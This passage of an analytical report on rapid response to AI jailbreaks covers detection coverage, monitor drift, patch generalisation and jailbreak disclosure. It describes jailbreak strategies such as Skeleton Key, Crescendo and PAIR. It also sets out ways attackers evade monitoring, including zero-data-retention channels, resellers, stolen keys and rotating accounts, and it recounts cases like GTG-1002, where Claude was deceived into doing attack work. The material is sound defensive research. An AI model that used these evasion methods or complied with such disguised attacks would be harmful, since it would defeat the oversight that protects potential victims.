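How much he gains by hoarding depends on whether he can write his questions in advance. Suppose that 70 of the 100 concern standard steps and the other 30 arise only when something goes wrong in the laboratory. He can collect answers to the 70 in an afternoon, but when the trouble starts some weeks later, the jailbreak has been fixed and he can't get the help that depends on his own results. Peng and colleagues similarly ask of any threat whether the attacker needs sustained, serial interaction with the jailbroken system or can do the damage with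 a small number of exchanges. A novice who doesn't know what can go wrong will find it hard to prepare his questions, although he could ask the jailbroken model to list the most likely problems.

For weapons that take months to build, the case for rapid response depends more on how much troubleshooting help the attacker needs from the AI model than on how long the project takes. A year-long project gives the developer no extra protection if the attacker needs the model only to write a plan at the start.

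A theft from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much someone can use a model before being noticed. An intruder found an exposed control page for one of METR's AI agents, prompted the agent to reveal its key to a commercial model and used the key for about three weeks. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, METR valued the usage at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The intruder stole a key rather than jailbreaking the model, and the dollar figure doesn't show how much of the use was harmful. But someone with that much access could easily collect 100 answers.

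A developer could slow hoarding by limiting how many questions an account can ask about a dangerous subject each day. The limit would require a classifier that still recognises the subject after a jailbreak has disguised the harm, and it would inconvenience honest researchers with many questions. An attacker could also split his questions across several accounts.

### More attackers after publication

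Clymer and colleagues also assume that the release of a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts or how far apart they occur. A jailbreak that circulates on a forum could easily change both. People who had dismissed a project as too difficult may now begin it, and many of them may begin in the same week.

In the table's invented example, with 20 attempts a year, a lasting universal jailbreak eventually raises the rate of successful attacks from 0.8 to 2.0 a year. If the rise is steady and takes nine months, and the developer's threshold is 1.2, risk crosses the threshold after three months, as in the paper's simulation. If publicity also doubles the number of attempts, the extra 20 eventually add another 2.0 successes a year. If that increase builds up over the same nine months, risk crosses the threshold after about 34 days, which leaves a developer that needs a month to correct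 the deployment about four days to notice the problem.

Real projects would not build up in a straight line, because new attackers need time before any of them can succeed. The true crossing would probably come later than 34 days, but it would still come well before the end of the three months that the one-month grace period was based on.

Publicity also helps the developer, whose staff can read the same forum. A public jailbreak may therefore attract many attempts during a short window, while a private one allows few attempts during a long window. The worst case for the developer is between these two, when a jailbreak spreads through a closed group of attackers who have no reason to report it.

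Other assumptions are already conservative. The simulated jailbreak makes the assistant as helpful as if it had no safeguards, whereas real jailbreaks can make answers less accurate. The red team may also tackle requests in whatever order is easiest, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. The researchers admit that some assumptions of the uplift model are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Here, a developer could do that by raising *a* from the day a jailbreak appears and counting every answer an attacker can ask for in advance as obtained on the first day. With those changes, the same safeguards would leave much less time for a repair, and in some cases none.

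### Threats that take months, hours or one answer

Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when failures are "low-stakes", meaning that each successful use of a jailbreak does relatively little harm and the developer can repair the safeguards before serious harm accumulates. The table applies the four-day window to threats of different speeds.

| Type of misuse | How long the attacker needs the AI model | What a repair after four days achieves |
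|---|---|---|
| Laboratory project with questions that depend on results | Weeks or months | Denies him most of the help |
| Laboratory project with questions prepared in advance | An afternoon | Stops only later attackers |
| Cyberattack carried out with AI agents | Hours | Protects only later victims |
| Harm from a single answer | One reply | Stops only later attackers |

Cyberattacks have become much faster. In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder already inside an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, searched for vulnerable systems and solved technical problems along the way. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the intruder obtained thousands of third-party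 credentials. At that speed, sixteen such campaigns could run one after another in a four-day window.

Google's threat analysts reported in September that they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November they had seen attackers' AI systems find and exploit vulnerabilities with no human involved. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes the evidence, which came from a server the attacker had left exposed. AI agents on the server compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looked for the flaw the patch had removed, then wrote and launched an attack that exploited it. Publishing the patch had made an attack more likely for anyone who had not yet installed it.

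Once inside a network, attackers also move faster. Microsoft says in its annual security report for 2026 that with AI, attackers need minutes rather than days to find credentials, spread to other machines and copy data out (Coker 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to move to another part of the network, and that the fastest took 27 seconds, according to TechRadar's *This is an AI arms race*.

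Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* gives a similar average of 34 minutes from another security company, ReliaQuest. ReliaQuest's customers took an average of 16 hours to contain an intrusion by hand and four minutes with automated tools. Both companies sell defences against fast attacks. Their averages cover intrusions in general, including some that may not have involved AI, and measure only one stage of an attack. But if a victim's own staff take 16 hours to contain an intrusion, an AI developer that first has to detect and confirm a jailbreak is unlikely to interrupt the attack.

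The fastest cases may overstate the threat. Much of the attack code that AI systems generated in 2025 did not work, according to a study by the security company VulnCheck cited in TechTarget's *News brief*. Google's analysts found that the automated tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch, though the analysts expect the tools to become stealthier.

People also still do part of the work. In the JadePuffer attack, which researchers described in July 2026, an AI agent got past a failed login in 31 seconds and encrypted more than 1,300 of the victim's records within minutes. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* reports that a person had set up the operation, directed it at the target and supplied stolen credentials. Such preparation can give a provider time to notice an attacker, but only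 if the attacker uses the provider's model during it. Microsoft researchers suspect that JadePuffer ran on an open-weight model, in which case no provider could have interrupted it at any stage.

Rapid response can still limit the total damage from fast attacks. If a jailbreak makes five additional attacks possible per day and each costs its victim $100,000, victims lose $2 million over a four-day window and $500,000 over a one-day window. Such a loss could be acceptable in a safety case if it fell below the threshold. But if one attack could shut down a hospital network, a single success might exceed the threshold. The calculation also changes if attackers run many campaigns at once. When AI agents carry out most of each attack, one person can attack far more victims per day, and the developer has to shorten the window in proportion to keep the damage constant.

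Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as a project that takes more than two weeks and assume that nobody succeeds faster, so their calculation leaves out a six-hour attack. They leave such fast threats as an open problem and say their safety case is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

In the extreme case, an attacker needs only one answer, so the developer has to block it in real time or keep the capability from the attacker altogether.

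Society can also make a jailbroken model's answer less useful to an attacker. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and repair vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers reach them. In their formulas, such measures reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage *D* when it does, but they don't change *E*(*r*), which measures how hard it is to evade safeguards. This protection works even if the developer doesn't notice the jailbreak, but it has to be in place before the attacker gets the answer.

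## Detecting misuse: what share is seen, and how soon

A developer can't start repairing a jailbreak until it knows about it. In the four-day example, the developer took three days to notice the attacker, and it might never have noticed a more careful one. Premise 2 of the argument for rapid response, that the developer notices successful misuse, is therefore a claim about how often it notices and how soon.

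Detection coverage is the share of successful misuse that the developer notices within a stated time. As a probability, it is

*C*(*t*) = P(the developer notices within time *t*, given that the misuse succeeded).

For example, 100 people might get serious help from a jailbroken model in a year. If the developer notices 40 of them within a day, its coverage at one day is 40%. If it notices 70 within a week and 80 within two months, its coverage rises to 70% and then 80%. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has at most two months to notice a jailbreak if the repair then takes a month, so the 80% figure applies. For a cyberattack that takes six hours, even the one-day figure is too high.

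Coverage also depends on what the developer counts. If ten people copy the same jailbreak from a forum and the developer catches one of them, it has detected 10% of the users but 100% of the techniques. A classifier retrained on that technique may stop all ten from using it again, though the other nine keep their accounts and the answers they already have. A simple count also gives a prank the same weight as a weapons project, so a developer could have high coverage overall and still miss most of the attackers who can do serious damage.

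### What each channel can miss

Developers learn of misuse through several channels.

| Channel | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later review by a stronger classifier | Harmful exchanges in stored logs | Disguised content and traffic that nobody stored |
| Summaries across conversations | A harmful project split into innocent-looking steps | A project spread over many accounts |
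| Human reviewers | Harm in ambiguous cases | Anything the software did not pass to them |
| Bug bounty | Jailbreaks that skilled testers can find | Jailbreaks outside the programme's subject or dates |
| Outside researchers | Jailbreaks that circulate publicly or work on several companies' models | Jailbreaks that attackers keep private |
| Threat intelligence | Organised groups and the accounts linked to them | Lone users with no known connections |

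Bounties and outside researchers can reveal that a jailbreak exists, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but they usually don't reveal who has been using it. If the developer has kept its logs, it can then search them for the technique.

A language model summarizes each conversation in a few lines, and the developer looks for patterns across all of an account's conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that was using Claude in April 2026 to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 real users within two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play and showed neither the deception nor the payments. The studio also used many throwaway accounts, so summaries of each account could have missed the scale of the operation.

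Threat intelligence staff investigate suspicious groups using account data, public information and outside tips. Such tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its report, neither of which it had already found by other means. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to a Russian propaganda operation that was already broadcasting daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about a Kenyan campaign.

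### Ten thousand false alarms for ten real cases

Successful misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, a service might have 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are successful misuse, and a detector that flags 95% of those cases (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless conversations.

On an average day, the detector flags 9 or 10 of the real cases and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the day's alarms take more than 830 hours, or the full working day of over 100 people. Reviewers may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly because so few are real.

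The developer could raise the alarm threshold. If its staff could review only 500 alarms a day, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.005%, and the detector would then miss more real cases.

It could also run a second, more expensive classifier on the 10,000 flagged conversations. If that classifier passes on 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 9 real cases and 100 false ones, which a small team can handle. But this calculation holds only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Both may well flag the same harmless question from a toxicologist, so more than 1% of the false alarms would probably get through. The second classifier also can't recover a case that the first one missed.

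Refused requests add to the workload. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on simulated records of AI agents carrying out harmful requests. The monitors also flagged a large share of users in a control where the agent was about to decline the request. The paper warns against taking its detection scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

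Alarms about refused requests can still be useful. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange, and found a covert platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. But a developer that counts refused requests as detected misuse will overstate its coverage, which is the share of successful misuse that it detects.

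### When repeated use gives an attacker away

An attacker who needs many answers gives the developer many chances to notice him. If each exchange has a 10% chance of detection, independently of the others, the developer has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of noticing at least one of 20 exchanges. Since a novice may need dozens of answers to make progress towards a weapon, a fairly weak detector could eventually find most novices.

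However, a novice can get several answers before the developer finds him. He has a 53% chance of still being unnoticed after six exchanges and a 35% chance after ten. The formula also leaves out time. If he asks all 20 questions in an hour, an overnight review of the logs comes too late to stop him.

The assumption that each exchange has an independent chance of being detected matters even more, because a jailbreak that hides the first exchange from the detector, for instance by having the model answer in substitute words, will probably hide the next 19 as well.

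| Effect of the jailbreak on the detector | Chance of detection per exchange | Chance over 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 10% | 88% |
| Half of the attackers blind the detector completely | 0% for those attackers, 20% for the rest | 49% |
| Every attacker almost blinds the detector | 0.5% | 10% |

The average chance per exchange is 10% in both of the first two rows. In the second row, a developer that measured only this average would expect to catch 88% of attackers but would catch 49%. Coverage in that row can never exceed 50%, however many questions the attackers ask.

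Evidence from outside the text can help detect misuse. A disguised question may get past a classifier, but the disguise doesn't hide how many requests an account sends or which other accounts share its payment card.

### Keeping a detector up to date

A detector's recall can also fall after release because attackers change their methods. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this decline on 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

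The harmless prompts came from a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers generated the other 3,000 from 76 jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. To imitate what attackers might have used on a given day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

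A detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers compared it with a detector that they retrained every week on new prompts, treating the previous version's labels of jailbreak or harmless as correct. When both were set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the unchanged detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole test and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels instead gave the same result, so human labelling brought no benefit after the first month.

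This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If a popular jailbreak changes by a few sentences, last week's detector still labels it correctly, and retraining on that label teaches the detector the new wording. But if a jailbreak looks completely new, the detector may label it harmless, and retraining then reinforces the mistake.

The detector missed more jailbreaks when it started with fewer human labels. With one week of human labels and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks if the researchers retrained it weekly and 4.4% if they retrained it monthly. With human labels throughout, the detector missed 0.2% on either schedule.

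Piet and colleagues also tried two automated attack methods that did not appear in the data, GCG and AutoDAN. The retrained detector caught only 14% of the GCG attacks that obtained harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that did.

For such cases the researchers built a second system, called active monitoring, which starts when a model's answer looks harmful. A language model separates the harmful question from the text around it, and the system puts ten other harmful questions into the same text. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the text as a universal jailbreak. It detected 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks.

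Active monitoring has a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. Both active monitoring and the experiments by Peng and colleagues also depend on software to recognise harmful answers. Software can recognise an openly violent reply more easily than a chemistry answer written in substitute words.

A developer today can't infer 99.7% coverage from the 0.3% miss rate. Three quarters of the jailbreaks came from the same 76 templates, so the detector was often tested on text it had seen before. Each attack was a single message, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. The test was also too small to show how the detector would perform across millions of conversations. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts, and 19,650 prompts are too few to confirm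 a rate of one in a million.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

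The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the hackers, though their disguise had worked long enough for them to launch their campaign. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. Its report, published on 13 November, does not give the date when the hackers first used Claude for an attack, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

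A monitor that looked for an unusually wide range of attack techniques might not have singled out GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each one for risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group stood out because its software let Claude link the techniques into a nearly autonomous attack.

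Heavy use doesn't always lead to quick detection. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a country where it does not offer Claude had been planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If each exchange had had a 10% chance of being detected, Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed within the first hundred exchanges. The real chance was presumably much lower, perhaps because the researcher was using older, weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic believes those models gave only limited help, and it does not claim the researcher intended harm.

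### Estimating the cases nobody saw

Reports of detected misuse can't show what share of all misuse a developer detects, because they leave out the cases it missed. A developer that bans 50 dangerous users in a year may have caught 50 out of 55 or 50 out of 5,000. If it bans 100 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at finding it.

Guru and colleagues' data have this problem. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their 832 accounts were also only a subset of those banned, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what the users did.

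A lack of detected cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have got past both the safeguards and the monitoring.

A developer can measure coverage directly by running test attacks. Its red team would open ordinary accounts and carry out realistic misuse projects without telling the monitoring staff. If the team succeeded in 200 projects and the staff noticed 160 of them within a week, one-week coverage of those attacks would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 85%. The developer could also record how many answers each tester obtained before the staff noticed.

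A red team's test result applies only to attacks like the ones it tried. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) gives a formula for monitors that use fixed rules, each of which recognises one pattern in an AI agent's actions. If attacks are spread evenly over *m* patterns and the rules cover *n* of them, the monitor catches *n*/*m* of the attacks. With rules for 20 of 100 patterns, it catches 20%. But if the red team plants only attacks that follow those 20 patterns, the test will show 100% coverage. A learned classifier may recognise some patterns it never saw in training, but a developer still has to test it on attacks that its builders did not choose.

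Another method estimates the number of missed cases from the overlap between two independent channels. Biologists use it to count fish: they mark some of the fish in a lake, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, a classifier might find 60 misuse cases in a year while tips from outside reveal 30, with 12 cases appearing on both lists. The classifier found 12 of the 30 cases in the tips, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all cases, the total is about

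60 × 30 / 12 = 150.

The two channels together found 78 different cases, so their combined coverage is about 52%.

This estimate is too optimistic if both channels tend to find the same careless attackers. If another 150 attackers use private jailbreaks that neither channel can detect, the calculation still gives a total of 150, but true coverage is 26%. Planted attacks can reveal part of this gap if the red team imitates careful attackers. The overlap method can reveal kinds of misuse the red team did not think of, so a developer would learn more from using both methods.

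### Traffic that the developer cannot review

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may need such an agreement to protect confidential information. Real-time classifiers can still block requests from these customers, but the provider has no stored text to classify, summarize or send to human reviewers later.

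If 20% of successful misuse passes through such customers unseen and the developer notices 80% of the rest, it detects 64% overall. That share will fall if attackers learn where the developer can't look. The covert platform for life scientists used a zero-data-retention service to hide its content. It also switched to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, so Anthropic might never see the most worrying ones. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-data-retention partners.

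Resellers make it harder for a developer to tell who is using its model. One unauthorised reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer took about an hour to draft a complete grant application with Claude for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A summary of the whole account would have mixed this project with the other customers' requests. Authorised cloud resellers can create a milder version of this problem, because they may know more about the customer than the developer does.

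Attackers can also disguise their use of a model as an honest customer's by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using a tool that switched between the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Another group used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

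Even with perfect logs, a company would see only how its own models are used. The dating-app studio used different companies' models for different jobs, so no company could see the whole operation in its own logs. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information, as OpenAI did with its tip about the Kenyan campaign.

### Researchers with no safe way to report

Outside researchers could catch some of what developers miss, but many have no good way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered a concrete way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

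OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that give help with CBRN weapons. Researchers have to be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all their findings. Anthropic's agreement applies even to jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. It is unclear whether the agreements allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The developer grades each report using criteria the researcher can't see, and it has a reason to understate the severity because a serious jailbreak is bad publicity.

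A researcher who is rejected, or who refuses to sign, has no safe way to report a CBRN jailbreak. Publishing it could help attackers before the developer has a fix, and testing for harmful answers may break the developer's terms of use. Anthropic has warned that some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting them.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't show how xAI handles other reports, but a developer that overlooks such an email misses a jailbreak that someone else has already found.

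Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. The company relies on feedback buttons and legal complaint forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried Google's forms and found no way to describe a jailbreak technique rather than a particular bad answer.

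Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover CBRN jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to dangerous details, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow them to inform governments and other affected companies.
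- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with other developers.

They propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected developer and give them a limited time to fix it before publication. It would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process.

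Both authors have a professional interest in better reporting. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Open channels would also attract weak and duplicate reports that somebody would have to sort through. But developers already have that problem with their own alarms, and a report with a working jailbreak is much easier to check than a suspicious conversation.

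A clearinghouse would also be a source of cases partly independent of the developers' classifiers, which would help with overlap estimates. It would publish how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them. Those repair times would cover only the part of the exposure window after a report arrived.

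## Whether a fix stops the whole class of attack

Even a developer that repairs a jailbreak within a day depends on premise 4, that the fix also blocks variants the developer has not seen. Patch generalisation is the extent to which a fix built from a few observed attacks does this. One way to express it is

*G* = 1 − *s*₁/*s*₀,

where *s*₀ is the attack success rate of unseen variants before the fix and *s*₁ is their success rate afterwards. If 40% of the variants worked before and 4% still work, *G* is 90%. A fix that recognises only the exact prompt somebody reported has a *G* close to zero.

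The figure depends heavily on which variants the tester picks. An attacker might reword a known jailbreak, disguise the same trick in a new way, or invent a different trick. A fix that stops reworded versions may do nothing against a different trick.

### The 2024 experiment

Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench to measure how well patches generalise. They took six published attack strategies and made an altered version of each, to imitate someone who modifies a jailbreak after a developer has blocked it.

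| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies | Translates, misspells or breaks up sensitive words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
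| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation step by step towards a forbidden subject | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a simple code | Uses Morse code |

They ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to collect examples for the defender, another 100 to test the same version of the attack, and a third 100 to test the altered version. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, screened the prompts sent to each model.

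The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then generated 1,000 variants per strategy, and the researchers compared five ways of using them:

- Fine-tuning the guard, which means training it further, on the variants and on harmless prompts.
- Having a language model write text-matching rules that catch the jailbreaks.
- Training a simple statistical classifier on numerical representations of the prompts.
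- Showing the guard the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a prompt.
- Adding a written reminder to the user's prompt that steers the model away from complying.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same version of the attacks and by 93.6% on the altered versions, averaged over the three models. If half of all attempts had worked before, about 2 in 1,000 would still work with the same version and 32 in 1,000 with the altered versions. The text-matching rules cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the same version, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions, because a rule that looks for particular wording is easy to escape by changing the wording.

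To measure how often the defended models refused harmless requests, the researchers ran them on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, after filtering out inappropriate content. All five methods increased refusals. Fine-tuning increased them least, partly because the harmless prompts in the guard's training data also came from WildChat and so resembled the test prompts. A developer whose users ask about toxicology or network security should expect a larger increase.

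### Why invented variants help

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak can learn to detect any feature of it. If the reported prompt asks for a film script in which a forger explains his methods, the classifier might learn to block film scripts, forgery, or the forger's name.

The generated variants narrow this down. The researchers told the language model to summarise the strategy in the example and apply it to a different harmful request, so one variant might be a film script about a burglar and another about a hacker. All the variants combine a fictional frame with a request for working methods, even though the names and crimes change. The training data also includes harmless prompts, such as ordinary questions about film scripts, so the classifier learns not to block a prompt just because it has a fictional frame.

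With no variants, the fine-tuned guard let through an average of 12% of attacks across the same and altered versions, and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 variants per strategy. When there were few or no variants, the researchers repeated examples until the training set was as large as the full one, so the improvement came from variety rather than the amount of text. Variants helped the text-matching rules and the statistical classifier less, roughly halving attack success rates. With no variants, the written reminder beat both the rules and the fine-tuned guard, but adding variants barely improved it.

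The quality of the variants matters too. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to generate them cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. One of the bad variants was supposed to disguise a request for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build a warning signal for a neighbourhood emergency plan. Training on that prompt as a jailbreak teaches the guard to block a harmless question, so a developer that automatically generates thousands of variants has reason to check them.

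### What the benchmark leaves out

Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody designed an attack against the retrained classifier. A real attacker can try a prompt, see it fail and try something else. The defender had also seen an example of every strategy in the test. The 93.6% therefore measures generalisation to new variants of six known strategies, and the experiment did not test a strategy the defender had never seen.

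The harmful requests were also fairly crude, such as asking for an identity theft plan. An expert's question about growing a pathogen may use the same vocabulary as a legitimate laboratory protocol, which gives a classifier less evidence to tell them apart. The scoring did not establish whether an answer would help anyone commit the crime in the request.

The experiment also left out elapsed time and assumed perfect detection, so the 93.6% applies only once a developer has noticed every strategy.

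### Fifty tries at 2%

Even a fix that generalises well leaves some attacks working, and an attacker can keep trying. If 2% of attempts still succeed, 50 independent attempts give him about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one success. Cutting the success rate from 50% to 2% therefore raises the average number of attempts he needs from 2 to 50, but he is still likely to succeed if he keeps trying.

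The reply is that each failed try also exposes the attacker. A blocked request is easier to notice than a successful one because a classifier has already flagged it. Suppose that each failed try has a 10% chance of getting his account banned. Every try then ends in success (probability *p*), in a ban (probability (1 − *p*)*d*, where *d* is the chance that a failure leads to a ban), or in another try. His chance of succeeding before he is banned, however long he persists, is

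*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098) ≈ 17%.

That is a large improvement on 64%, but it holds only if a banned attacker can't return. An attacker who can open five accounts one after another gets back to about 60%. The developer also can't raise *d* without limit, because honest users trigger the classifier too and would lose their accounts.

The reply is much stronger against someone who needs several answers, provided that each one requires a separate lucky success. With one account, the chance of getting three answers before a ban is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. The reply fails if the first success gives the attacker a universal jailbreak, because the second and third answers then take almost no extra effort. An average residual rate of 2% could mean either that every prompt has a small chance of getting through, or that 2% of prompts work every time and the attacker only has to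 find one. A developer can tell which is true by taking each attack that succeeded after the fix and running it again on new requests.

### Later defences that learn from a few examples

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) objected that retraining a model after every new jailbreak is expensive and can make it lose earlier skills. This objection applies less to the fix that worked best in RapidResponseBench, which retrained only a separate guard that can protect several models at once.

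Their alternative leaves the models unchanged. The developer keeps a library that starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When someone identifies a new jailbreak, the developer adds examples of it, each with a safe reply. The system compares each incoming prompt with the library and puts the four closest examples before it to show the model how to respond. With 8 to 16 examples of a new attack in the library, the search nearly always found the right ones for two of the three attacks tested.

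The researchers added 100 examples per attack and tested three small open-weight models. The success rate of a jailbreak that translated requests into Marathi fell from 13.3% to zero, ReNeLLM's from 58.3% to 9.7%, and Skeleton Key's from 53.4% to 20.4%. On Qwen, one of the three models, Skeleton Key still worked 32.6% of the time, compared with 42.9% with no defence. A library of examples is quick to update, but the remaining success rates for ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key are far above the 2% used in the retry arithmetic.

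*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that flags prompts unlike its training data and updates on them. It reached its best performance against each new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for Llama Guard. But a guard of this kind can only learn from prompts it flags as unusual, and a later test showed that weakness.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the later test and report it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which describes the commercial guardrail of Sangfor, a security company where several of them work. Sangfor has updated the guardrail since April 2026 with a largely automatic system. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, and the system retrains a small classifier and checks it. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours. Over two months, the system closed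 14 of 15 new threats.

The company published scores for six of these threats, in the order it dealt with them. The score, F1, combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Threat | Before any fix | Just before its own fix | After its own fix | After all six fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
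| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

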